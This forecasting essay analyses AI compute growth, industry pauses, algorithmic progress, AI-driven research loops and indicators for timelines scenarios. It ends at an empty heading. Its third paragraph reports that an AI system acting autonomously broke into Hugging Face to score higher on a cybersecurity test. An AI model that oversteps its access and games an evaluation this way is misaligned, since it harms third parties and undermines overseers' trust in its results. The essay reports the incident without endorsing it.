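AI companies have also begun to slow down voluntarily. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft, and that no incident prompted the decision (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

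Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both judgements could be right. Anthropic may lose its place in the race, but AI progress continues through rivals' training and Anthropic's smaller experiments. Hardware also improves in the meantime. If the largest training systems grow 3.55-fold a year, a run that starts six weeks late can use 16 per cent more compute.

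OpenAI has paused as well, but in response to an incident. An AI system, acting autonomously, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A company that slows down alone mostly gives up its lead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies need "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

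A law could bind every developer in a country. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a jurisdiction can build AI above a specified level of capability, and suggests it may be good to start with domestic regulation. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would not apply until about the end of 2028, when chip supply may already be slowing the industry. American limits would also leave Chinese developers free to continue.

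A slowdown that companies or governments choose has different effects from one forced by a shortage of money or hardware. When money runs out, companies cancel orders and chip rents fall. When chips run short, rents rise and developers can't get as many as they want. If companies or governments limit training instead, factories can keep producing chips, and developers can use them to serve customers. Once the limit ends, the next training run can be much larger. If the world's AI compute grew 2.5-fold during a one-year pause, a developer with the same share of it could train with 2.5 times as much compute as before. That would recover some of the progress lost during the pause, whereas an industry short of chips would have no such reserve to draw on.

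That reserve would shrink if the pause also hurt revenue. Patel argues that companies earn less per megawatt when they hold back their best models, because rivals' models become competitive again, and that this leaves them less to spend on new compute. A long limit on releases could therefore weaken the self-funding loop, and by the time the limit ended, investors might no longer be willing to pay for the next round.

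## Whether better algorithms can make up for slower compute

A developer that cannot get more chips can still try to improve the algorithms it runs on the ones it has. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year on a flat budget, with 1.4-fold coming from cheaper hardware and threefold from better algorithms. A tenfold gain would then take about 19 months, compared with nearly seven years from cheaper hardware alone. But the threefold figure comes from years when compute was growing fast, and algorithms might improve more slowly without that growth.

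### What the estimates measure

Algorithmic progress includes anything that reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, such as a new architecture, a better training method or cleaner data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Epoch AI derives an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year from that comparison.

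The familiar threefold estimate comes from a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI's Anson Ho and others. It is based on how well models predict text, so it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning and everything else developers do after pretraining. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated 3.5-fold a year from the compute a model needs to reach a given METR time horizon, which captures some of the gains made after pretraining. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one index of ability and got about sixfold. The tenfold figure is Ho's personal guess for all stages of training combined.

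These estimates are imprecise, with 95 per cent intervals of 1.5 to 64 for the threefold estimate and about 2 to 37 for the 3.5-fold one. Parker Whitfill has also pointed out that one of Ho's methods assumes all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date, which could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Agreement between estimates is also less reassuring than it looks, because they don't all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that imply halving times of six to eight months, but one of them is based on falling prices for using open models and doesn't measure training directly.

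Much higher estimates measure how quickly other developers catch up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reach an existing level of ability with the least compute so far. A developer that is catching up can train on the outputs of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the stronger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. The leading developer has no stronger model to copy, so distillation does little to advance the frontier. Sixtyfold yearly progress in catching up would hurt profit margins, but it would not bring transformative AI closer at anything like that speed.

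### How much of the progress depends on compute

Some algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. A modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the total gain is more than 20,000-fold. The switch to Transformers and the better balance between model size and data that the Chinchilla study introduced account for 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

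On this account, much of what looks like a steady flow of inventions came from developers getting more out of a few old ideas as they enlarged their training runs. Cunningham and colleagues put the gain at 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If training runs stopped growing, the pace might fall towards 1.5-fold a year.

There is little evidence for this at the scales that matter. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at no more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, extrapolated across five orders of magnitude, and did not study gains from reinforcement learning. Ho notes that models improved considerably in the year to February 2026 though training compute grew little, which scale alone cannot explain. Researchers may also have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to do large runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that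 work with a fixed amount of compute, as university laboratories already do.

Better data probably explains part of the gap. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, and they spend billions of dollars on data and on practice tasks for reinforcement learning. This kind of progress depends more on money than on chips, so it could continue through a chip shortage but would slow if revenue fell short.

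New algorithms also need testing, and experiments took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Many ideas that look good on a small model fail on a large one, so researchers have to test them at close to full size. Nobody has a good estimate of how far cleverer researchers could make up for fewer experiments, and an attempt to measure this from changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute was inconclusive.

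### A model in which progress follows compute

Whitfill and colleagues work out what happens if experiments are the only thing that limits algorithmic progress. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is compute for experiments. F can be any smooth function. In the second equation, λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as efficiency rises.

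Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, efficiency speeds up or slows down until the extra experiments exactly offset the growing difficulty. In that steady state, with all growth rates in logarithms:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

The first equation makes growth in the time horizon equal to γ times the growth of effective compute, where γ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. If training and experiment compute both grow at rate g, then:

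growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that is possible only if γ was constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, so doubling training compute with the same algorithms lengthens the time horizon by 37 per cent. For the time horizon to double every seven months, effective compute must then grow nearly 14-fold a year. Training compute grew about 3.9-fold a year, and they attribute the remaining factor of 3.5 to better algorithms.

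At OpenAI, total research compute and time horizons grew at almost the same rate. The table starts from METR's 16-hour horizon of autumn 2026 and shows what would follow if this relationship continued.

| Yearly growth in research compute | Where the rate comes from | Doubling time of the horizon | Years to month-long tasks | Years to year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | The trend to 2025 | 7 months | 2 | 4 |
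| 2.2-fold | Nesov's revised forecast after 2028 | 11 months | 3 | 6 |
| 1.56-fold | The lithography limit | 19 months | 5 | 11 |
| 1.4-fold | Flat budgets | 25 months | 7 | 14 |

Whitfill and colleagues used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to check whether γ is constant. Each family includes models of several sizes that use the same algorithms but differ in training compute. They measured the Llama models' time horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks. If the theory is right, plotting the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

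A single slope fitted to all 30 data points gave an R² of 0.906, where 1 is a perfect fit. The trend levelled off for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the biggest with too little data. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949. A curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better, at 0.972.

This supports the first equation reasonably well across about four orders of magnitude, although the evidence comes from only two families. But it does not test the second equation, which makes algorithmic progress slow when compute growth slows, because algorithms within a family are fixed.

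That equation also rules out self-sustaining software progress by assumption. AI that did the work of a thousand researchers would have no effect in it, because E contains only compute. Whitfill and colleagues state this, and they also try a version that includes human researchers but not AI ones. In that version, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

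### The forecasts and the record since 2024

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecasts on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in September 2025. Under that projection, compute growth stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. They forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on a simple extrapolation. For 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years.

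Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. Diminishing returns make the delays longer. With the curved fit, AI reaches even week-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability seven years late instead of two. The projection predates the 2026 surge in AI revenue, so its exact dates are outdated, but the pattern would hold for any slowdown that starts before AI reaches the milestone.

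The faster growth of time horizons since 2024 is harder to fit into the model. Horizons have doubled about every four months, which is roughly eightfold growth a year. OpenAI's own figures show its computing capacity growing about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and under the old relationship the horizon would then double every seven or eight months. So compute accounts for about half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, or about two thirds on Epoch AI's higher estimate of fourfold growth. The faster growth also removes a premise of the derivation, which inferred a constant γ from horizons that grew at a constant rate.

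Reinforcement learning may explain some of the extra growth, because developers increased the compute they used for it much faster than their total compute. But that expansion is largely over and horizon growth has not visibly slowed, so something outside the model may also be speeding up algorithmic progress, and the obvious candidate is AI's own work on algorithms.

### A model in which AI improves its own algorithms

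Cunningham and colleagues build their model around that possibility. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers to find better algorithms. They call progress self-sustaining if it would speed up even with a fixed number of people and a fixed amount of compute, which is close to the situation of an industry waiting for hardware. The condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

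return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be about threefold a year, so the ratio is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen about 15 points with each tenfold increase in effective compute. The last term in the condition is then 6.5, so one more point takes roughly 15 per cent more effective compute.

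Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's progress would be self-sustaining if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

The current figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In a 2026 Anthropic survey, engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). This estimate is rough because it relies on the engineers' impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

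It may also overstate the loop because research needs experiments as well as people. Salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people contribute a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total only 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per point.

Other adjustments bring the threshold closer. The 9 per cent is an average, and AI has become much more useful recently. If the whole gain came in the last eight points, it would be 19 per cent a point, already above the threshold. The threshold depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is probably not self-sustaining yet but could become so soon, and the calculation does not support a firmer conclusion.

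A loop below the threshold still multiplies the progress that comes from outside inputs, as the revenue loop does. The multiplier is 1 / (1 − s), where s is the product of the three numbers. At 9 per cent a point, s is about 0.6 and the multiplier is 2.4. At 3 per cent, s is 0.2 and the multiplier is only 1.2.

Past algorithmic progress fits the smaller figure, 3 per cent a point, better than 9 per cent. Suppose the number of researchers triples and compute grows 3.55-fold each year. At 9 per cent a point, algorithmic efficiency in the model's steady state improves more than 100-fold a year, far above any estimate for the frontier. At 3 per cent, it improves about sixfold. The 9 per cent figure could still be right if AI's help is too recent to have had its full effect.

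### Bottlenecks and lopsided progress

The loop can also weaken as AI improves. If AI takes over coding but still lacks the judgement to choose good experiments, human attention becomes the limit. If it proposes more experiments than the company can run, compute becomes the limit. Each new generation of models also takes months to train. Forethought examines training time and limited compute for experiments in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* and still finds an acceleration on fixed hardware plausible, because algorithms have probably improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown.

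METR measured diminishing returns in one case, when it asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, apparently because they had run out of easy ones. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each further 1 per cent gain in speed.

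There is also a limit to how much some algorithms can improve. If the code that runs a chip already reaches half of the chip's theoretical speed, AI can at most double the code's speed. A loop that depends on such gains would produce a short burst of progress and then stall.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) combines people and compute differently. As AI takes over research tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so automating 90 per cent of the tasks gives each remaining one ten times as much human attention. But progress also depends on compute, and ideas get harder to find. Research therefore speeds up by less than the increase in attention per task, and slower compute growth would delay 99 per cent automation beyond the predicted date of around 2032.

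An acceleration could also be limited to the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms. AI might then improve quickly at mathematics and software but slowly at most office work. A broad acceleration requires better algorithms to keep raising the wider abilities too. If their effect on those abilities shrinks as efficiency rises, the threshold for broad acceleration is higher than 15 per cent a point.

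### Speed-ups inside the laboratories

Employees' reports of how much AI helps them vary widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, much less than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's employees reported. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The much smaller rise in software releases among other developers suggests that lines of code are a poor measure of progress.

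Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes a better measure, based on how much effort a piece of code would take. The share of working days on which a contributor to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2 per cent to about 8 per cent in the year to mid-2026. This fourfold rise is substantial, but it covers one project and does not show whether the research built on that code advanced any faster.

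Some evidence suggests that AI is also improving at judgement. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about how to continue a research project with those of its own researchers. Models from 2025 did as well as people, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* reports that Anthropic's models also now beat people at speeding up model training when both have the same limited time. The NanoGPT results suggest that people would do better relative to the models with a longer deadline.

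How companies use their own chips may be better evidence than what they say. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. That compute could have gone to experiments, so OpenAI must think the coders are worth running. It did not say how large the share had become, and the share may still be small if it started out tiny.

People inside the companies expect more. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited the drastic pace of progress since about the summer as a reason to slow down. They can see results that outsiders cannot, but none has published a measurement of how much faster research now turns ideas into better models.

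### What happens when compute is cut

The AI Futures Project has built the most detailed public model of how AI might automate AI research. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, partly because its estimate of the help from AI before that point was lower. The forecasts soon moved earlier again. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI good enough to replace all of a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

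*How much slower does takeoff go with 10× less compute?* uses a modified version of the model to estimate what would happen if a developer suddenly lost 90 per cent of its research compute. Progress towards a given level of ability would become about six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. The cut affects training, experiments and AI researchers. But the developer keeps its existing models, and its algorithms keep improving during the longer time it takes to train the next one.

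With λ and β as in Whitfill and colleagues' second equation, a cut by a factor of k makes progress slower by a factor of:

k^((λ + β) / (1 + β))

A tenfold cut makes progress nearly ten times slower if new ideas quickly become harder to find, which means β is large. If ideas barely get harder to find, progress slows only by a factor of 10^λ, the direct effect of running fewer experiments.

A flat budget would have a similar effect within a few years. If a developer's compute grew 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold, then after about two and a half years it would have a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had. On this estimate, its progress at a given level of ability would then be about six times slower. Even AI that did most of the research would not come close to making up the difference.

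Interrupting the research loop while compute keeps growing has a much smaller effect. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research on the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, projects that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar result for superintelligence. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

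Full automation could bring a large gain even if progress never became self-sustaining. *Full automation of AI R&D probably yields a large speed-up* describes a model run that just misses the threshold for self-sustaining progress, in which the year after full automation still brings a little more than two years' worth of progress at the normal pace. The post warns that compute may be growing more slowly by then, which would lower that normal pace. One commenter expects most of the speed-up to disappear once compute growth slows, because researchers will have used up the easy discoveries that larger experiments made possible.

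### How soon a slowdown would show

AI progress would probably slow some time after compute growth did. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt tentatively suggested a lag of "maybe 2-3 years". He expected compute growth to slow by around 2029, so AI progress would visibly slow in about 2031 or 2032. There are reasons to expect a delay of about that length.

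Developers could first move compute from other uses into training. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years. Developers would have less compute for experiments, but this would hold back only later models.

Algorithmic progress would also take time to slow. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, efficiency approaches its steady state with a half-life of some months while compute is growing fast. Suppose that half-life is six months and compute growth suddenly drops from 3.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year. By the second equation, half of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would arrive after about 8 months, three quarters after 19 months and nine tenths after more than three years. A year of good results after budgets levelled off would therefore be weak evidence that algorithms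 could make up for slower compute.

### What the models imply for each scenario

If the threshold is two orders of magnitude away, the industry will probably reach it before compute growth slows, using money it can already raise. All of the models allow this. Whitfill and colleagues' model continues the trend. Cunningham and colleagues' model adds a chance of arriving sooner, because a loop that crossed the threshold on the way could make the remaining progress without further spending. The AI Futures Project's forecast of automated coding in 2028 fits this scenario well.

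In the self-funding scenario, if algorithmic progress depends on compute, compute grows faster when sales are strong and slower when they are weak. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year regardless of compute, an elasticity of revenue of 0.39 supports 3.55-fold growth in compute, and an elasticity of 0.25 still supports 2.3-fold growth. If algorithms instead follow compute as Whitfill and colleagues suggest, with λ/β at their figure of 0.95, the same elasticities give 4.1-fold and 1.9-fold growth. Disappointing sales would then slow algorithmic progress as well as hardware purchases, and the resulting weaker models would hold back sales further. A strong research loop would reduce this effect by improving models even in a year when the industry could not buy many more chips.

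The models' results differ most for the waiting-for-hardware scenario. The table assumes a flat budget with hardware improving 1.4-fold a year. The rows for the research loop also assume that the number of researchers stays constant and that compute makes up two thirds of research costs.

| How algorithms behave on a flat budget | Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years for 2 orders of magnitude | Years for 8 orders of magnitude |
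|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep improving at Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 14-fold | 1.7 | 7 |
| Keep improving at the usual estimate | 3-fold | 4.2-fold | 3.2 | 13 |
| Research loop at 9% a point | 2.8-fold | 3.9-fold | 3.4 | 14 |
| Fall to the pace measured at small scale | 1.5-fold | 2.1-fold | 6.2 | 25 |
| Research loop at 3% a point | 1.4-fold | 2.0-fold | 6.7 | 27 |
| Follow compute | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 7.0 | 28 |

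The first two rows are optimistic because they assume that algorithms can keep improving without growing compute. The last is probably too pessimistic, given how much faster time horizons have grown than compute since 2024. Above 15 per cent a point, the research loop has no steady rate and the wait could end abruptly, at least for the abilities that the loop improves.

A narrow acceleration might only partly end the wait. AI that transformed science would count as transformative even if revenue and budgets stayed flat. The wait would continue in the rest of the economy until the algorithms AI discovered also worked for jobs where nobody can quickly check the answer.

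## Indicators that would tell the scenarios apart

Most news about AI fits more than one of the three scenarios. If models solve twice as many hard mathematics problems in 2027 as in 2026, transformative AI could still be either one or eight orders of magnitude of effective compute away. A good indicator should differ between the scenarios, change early enough to be useful, and be hard for companies with an interest in the answer to distort.

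Forecasters use a likelihood ratio to measure how well an observation distinguishes two scenarios. The ratio is the observation's probability in one scenario divided by its probability in the other. Suppose AI revenue has an 80 per cent chance of doubling next year in the self-funding scenario and a 20 per cent chance in the waiting-for-hardware scenario. If revenue then doubles, the odds of self-funding against waiting rise fourfold. When the ratio is close to 1, even dramatic news barely changes the odds.

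*Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* recommends watching for specific abilities between today's AI and AGI, because they give some warning before AGI's arrival is obvious. Distorted indicators are harder to avoid than late ones, because a developer can train for a benchmark or publish only its best results. 80,000 Hours calls revenue the hardest benchmark to game, because customers have to pay, but a company still chooses how to annualise its sales.

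METR's time horizons only partly meet these standards. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* quotes Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, who considers it "impossible to draw meaningful conclusions" from them. That seems too strong, since the doubling time barely changes when analysts allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. But time horizons have no agreed end point. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody knows what time horizon such an AI would have, or whether it would even be finite.

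The group now prefers coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecast extrapolates uplift minus one. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a finishing line of 20:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months

That gives a date of about May 2028. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest, it would take 15 months. The endpoint is clearer than for time horizons, but most of the data are employees' impressions, which are easier to distort than METR's tests.

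### Newman's list, nearly two years later

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (January 2025), the software entrepreneur Steve Newman described the slowest and fastest paths to AGI he could defend and listed the differences between them that outsiders could see. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95 per cent of economic activity.

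On Newman's slow path, AI improves mainly at well-defined tasks with right answers. Agents continue to disappoint well past 2030, AI makes AI researchers only about twice as fast, and budgets stop growing exponentially. On the fast path, AI produces its own training data and runs far more experiments than people could, and several breakthroughs remove its remaining weaknesses. Even on this path, Newman had trouble imagining AGI in less than four years. If AI was on the fast path, he expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

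| Newman's indicator | Triggered by December 2026? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning keeps improving and spreads beyond tasks with right answers | Yes in mathematics and code, partly elsewhere | Models saturated FrontierMath; METR found none of their evaluation designs useful |
| AI handles jobs that need a company's internal information | Partly | Agents do weeks of financial analysis; no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee |
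| AI makes fewer silly mistakes and resists trickery | Not clearly | Models manage 16-hour tasks half the time, but only 3-hour tasks at 80 per cent reliability |
| Agents spread and work for hours at a time | Yes in software | Coding agents became widely useful in early 2026 |
| Users give AI longer and longer tasks | Yes in software | OpenAI's automated intern can do some tasks that take days |
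| Adoption goes beyond early adopters | Not yet | Most American firms use AI lightly or not at all |
| A larger model improves on many fronts at once | Yes, a few months late | Anthropic's Mythos |
| Spending on data centres grows geometrically | Yes | The four largest companies roughly doubled theirs in 2026 |
| At least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models | Unclear | Large teams of cooperating agents; no solution yet for learning on the job |

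This is much more than the slow path allows and somewhat less than Newman required for the fast path. The reasoning indicator has moved furthest. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that over ten days in November, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, and proofs separating major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty.

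Newman also wanted this progress to extend to tasks without right answers, and the evidence on that is mixed. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50 per cent time horizon is about 20 times as long on programming tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of four. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. The same model's horizon could therefore be 40 to 60 times as long on easily checked programming as on everyday work. Newman's slow path includes a large gap of this kind, but it also has progress stalling on the longer checkable tasks, which has not happened.

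Whether the breakthrough indicator has been met is a matter of judgement. Newman asked for a fundamentally new technique, ideally one that would let AI keep learning as it works. 80,000 Hours describes training that rewards cooperation, which has allowed thousands of agents to work together, but researchers are still looking for a way to update a model's parameters continually.

Newman's list is more useful for telling a near threshold from a distant one than for judging whether scaling can pay for itself. Its only indicator directly about money is spending, which would rise in both the near-threshold and the self-funding scenarios.

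### How much faster Anthropic's research has become

Newman thought the most important question was how much AI accelerates AI research, and he doubted that anyone outside the leading companies could tell. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives outsiders a partial answer. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

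Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure this. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

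Other reasonable analyses gave accelerations from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold. With models from all developers included, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check the main conclusion.

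If the estimate is right, AI has made individual researchers far more than twice as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share of the acceleration.

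Researchers also need experiments, and AI does not directly supply more chips to run them. If people and experiments matter equally, people's productivity has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires a 4- to 9-fold rise. Sustaining the faster pace takes still more effort because the easy ideas run out sooner, so Cotra's final guess is that productivity has to rise about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

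The same calculation with the 1.4-fold figure for all developers gives a gain of only about threefold, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find. That is still more than the twofold gain on Newman's slow path.

The rise in research effort per point of capability is more useful for telling the scenarios apart. If AI made researchers two to four times as productive in April and ten times in October, then by Cotra's square-root rule research effort rose 1.6- to 2.2-fold in those six months. Over the same period, the models gained 7.5 points if they improved at the long-run pace of 15 a year, or about 14 at METR's faster pace. Research effort therefore rose by 3 to 11 per cent per point, compared with the roughly 15 per cent at which progress would sustain itself. The inputs are rough enough that the true figure could be on either side of that threshold.

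### What each scenario predicts for 2027 to 2030

The ranges below are judgements based on the growth rates that forecasters and companies have reported, and some of the ranges overlap. The last column gives the delay between a change and the first public sign of it.

| Indicator and latest value | Near-threshold | Self-funding | Waiting for hardware | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs (about 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, an estimate) | Grows 3- to 5-fold a year until the threshold | Grows 2- to 3.5-fold a year, less if chips run short | Grows about 1.4-fold a year once developers have used their spare chips | 1–2 years |
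| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic ($131 billion run rate, growing about 2.4-fold a year) | Any rate before the threshold | At least doubles each year, to about $1 trillion by late 2029 | Grows less than 1.5-fold a year, then levels off | 1–3 months |
| Guidance on capital expenditure ($720–740 billion for the four largest companies in 2026) | Rises even if revenue disappoints | Rises with revenue | Falls, possibly by more than half, then levels off | Up to 3 months |
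| Rental price of an H100 chip ($2.74 an hour) | Stays high as developers compete for chips | Falls slowly as better chips arrive | Falls fast, possibly below the cost of replacing the chip | Days to weeks |
| EUV machines for making chips (about 70 deliveries in 2026) | Orders rise to 100 a year or more | Orders rise to 100 a year or more | Chipmakers postpone orders; deliveries stall near 80 or fall | 3–12 months |
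| Gain in research effort per point of capability (3–11 per cent) | Passes 15 per cent | Stays between about 5 and 15 per cent | Stays below about 5 per cent | 6–12 months, if a company cooperates |
| Success on long, ill-defined tasks (no useful evaluation designs in METR's tests) | AI reliably completes week-long projects by 2028 | AI reaches that level around 2030 | Little progress, even as scores on checkable tasks rise | 6–12 months |
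| Price-performance of chips (improving 1.49-fold a year) | 1.4- to 1.5-fold a year | 1.4- to 1.5-fold a year | 1.4-fold at first, perhaps 1.2-fold later | 1–3 years |

The financial indicators mainly separate the self-funding scenario from the waiting-for-hardware scenario. They are poor indicators of a near threshold, because an industry close to transformative AI and one that just earns good money would both order as many chips as they could get. Research effort per point and success on ill-defined tasks are better indicators of one. A near threshold would be easiest to recognise if revenue were weak but research productivity and spending kept rising, since investors would then be paying for something other than current sales.

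Price-performance barely distinguishes the scenarios before 2030, but the table includes it because it determines how long a wait for hardware would last.

In a downturn, the signals would arrive in a fairly predictable order. Rents for computing power would fall within weeks, and guidance would fall within a quarter. Chipmakers would postpone equipment orders over the following year, but data centres already under construction would keep adding compute for about two years. AI progress might not visibly slow for another two or three years. Anyone who waited for disappointing models might not learn of a 2028 downturn until the early 2030s.

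Revenue growth is more informative when compared with gains in capability. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading developer's annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index, or about 17 per cent a point. If models gained another 15 points in 2027 and revenue only doubled, revenue would have grown by less than 5 per cent a point. That would be an early sign that better models no longer bring in enough new money, even though the doubling would look healthy by itself. Some of the leader's growth so far came from customers it won from rivals, so the figure for the whole industry is probably lower.

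### Signals that mislead

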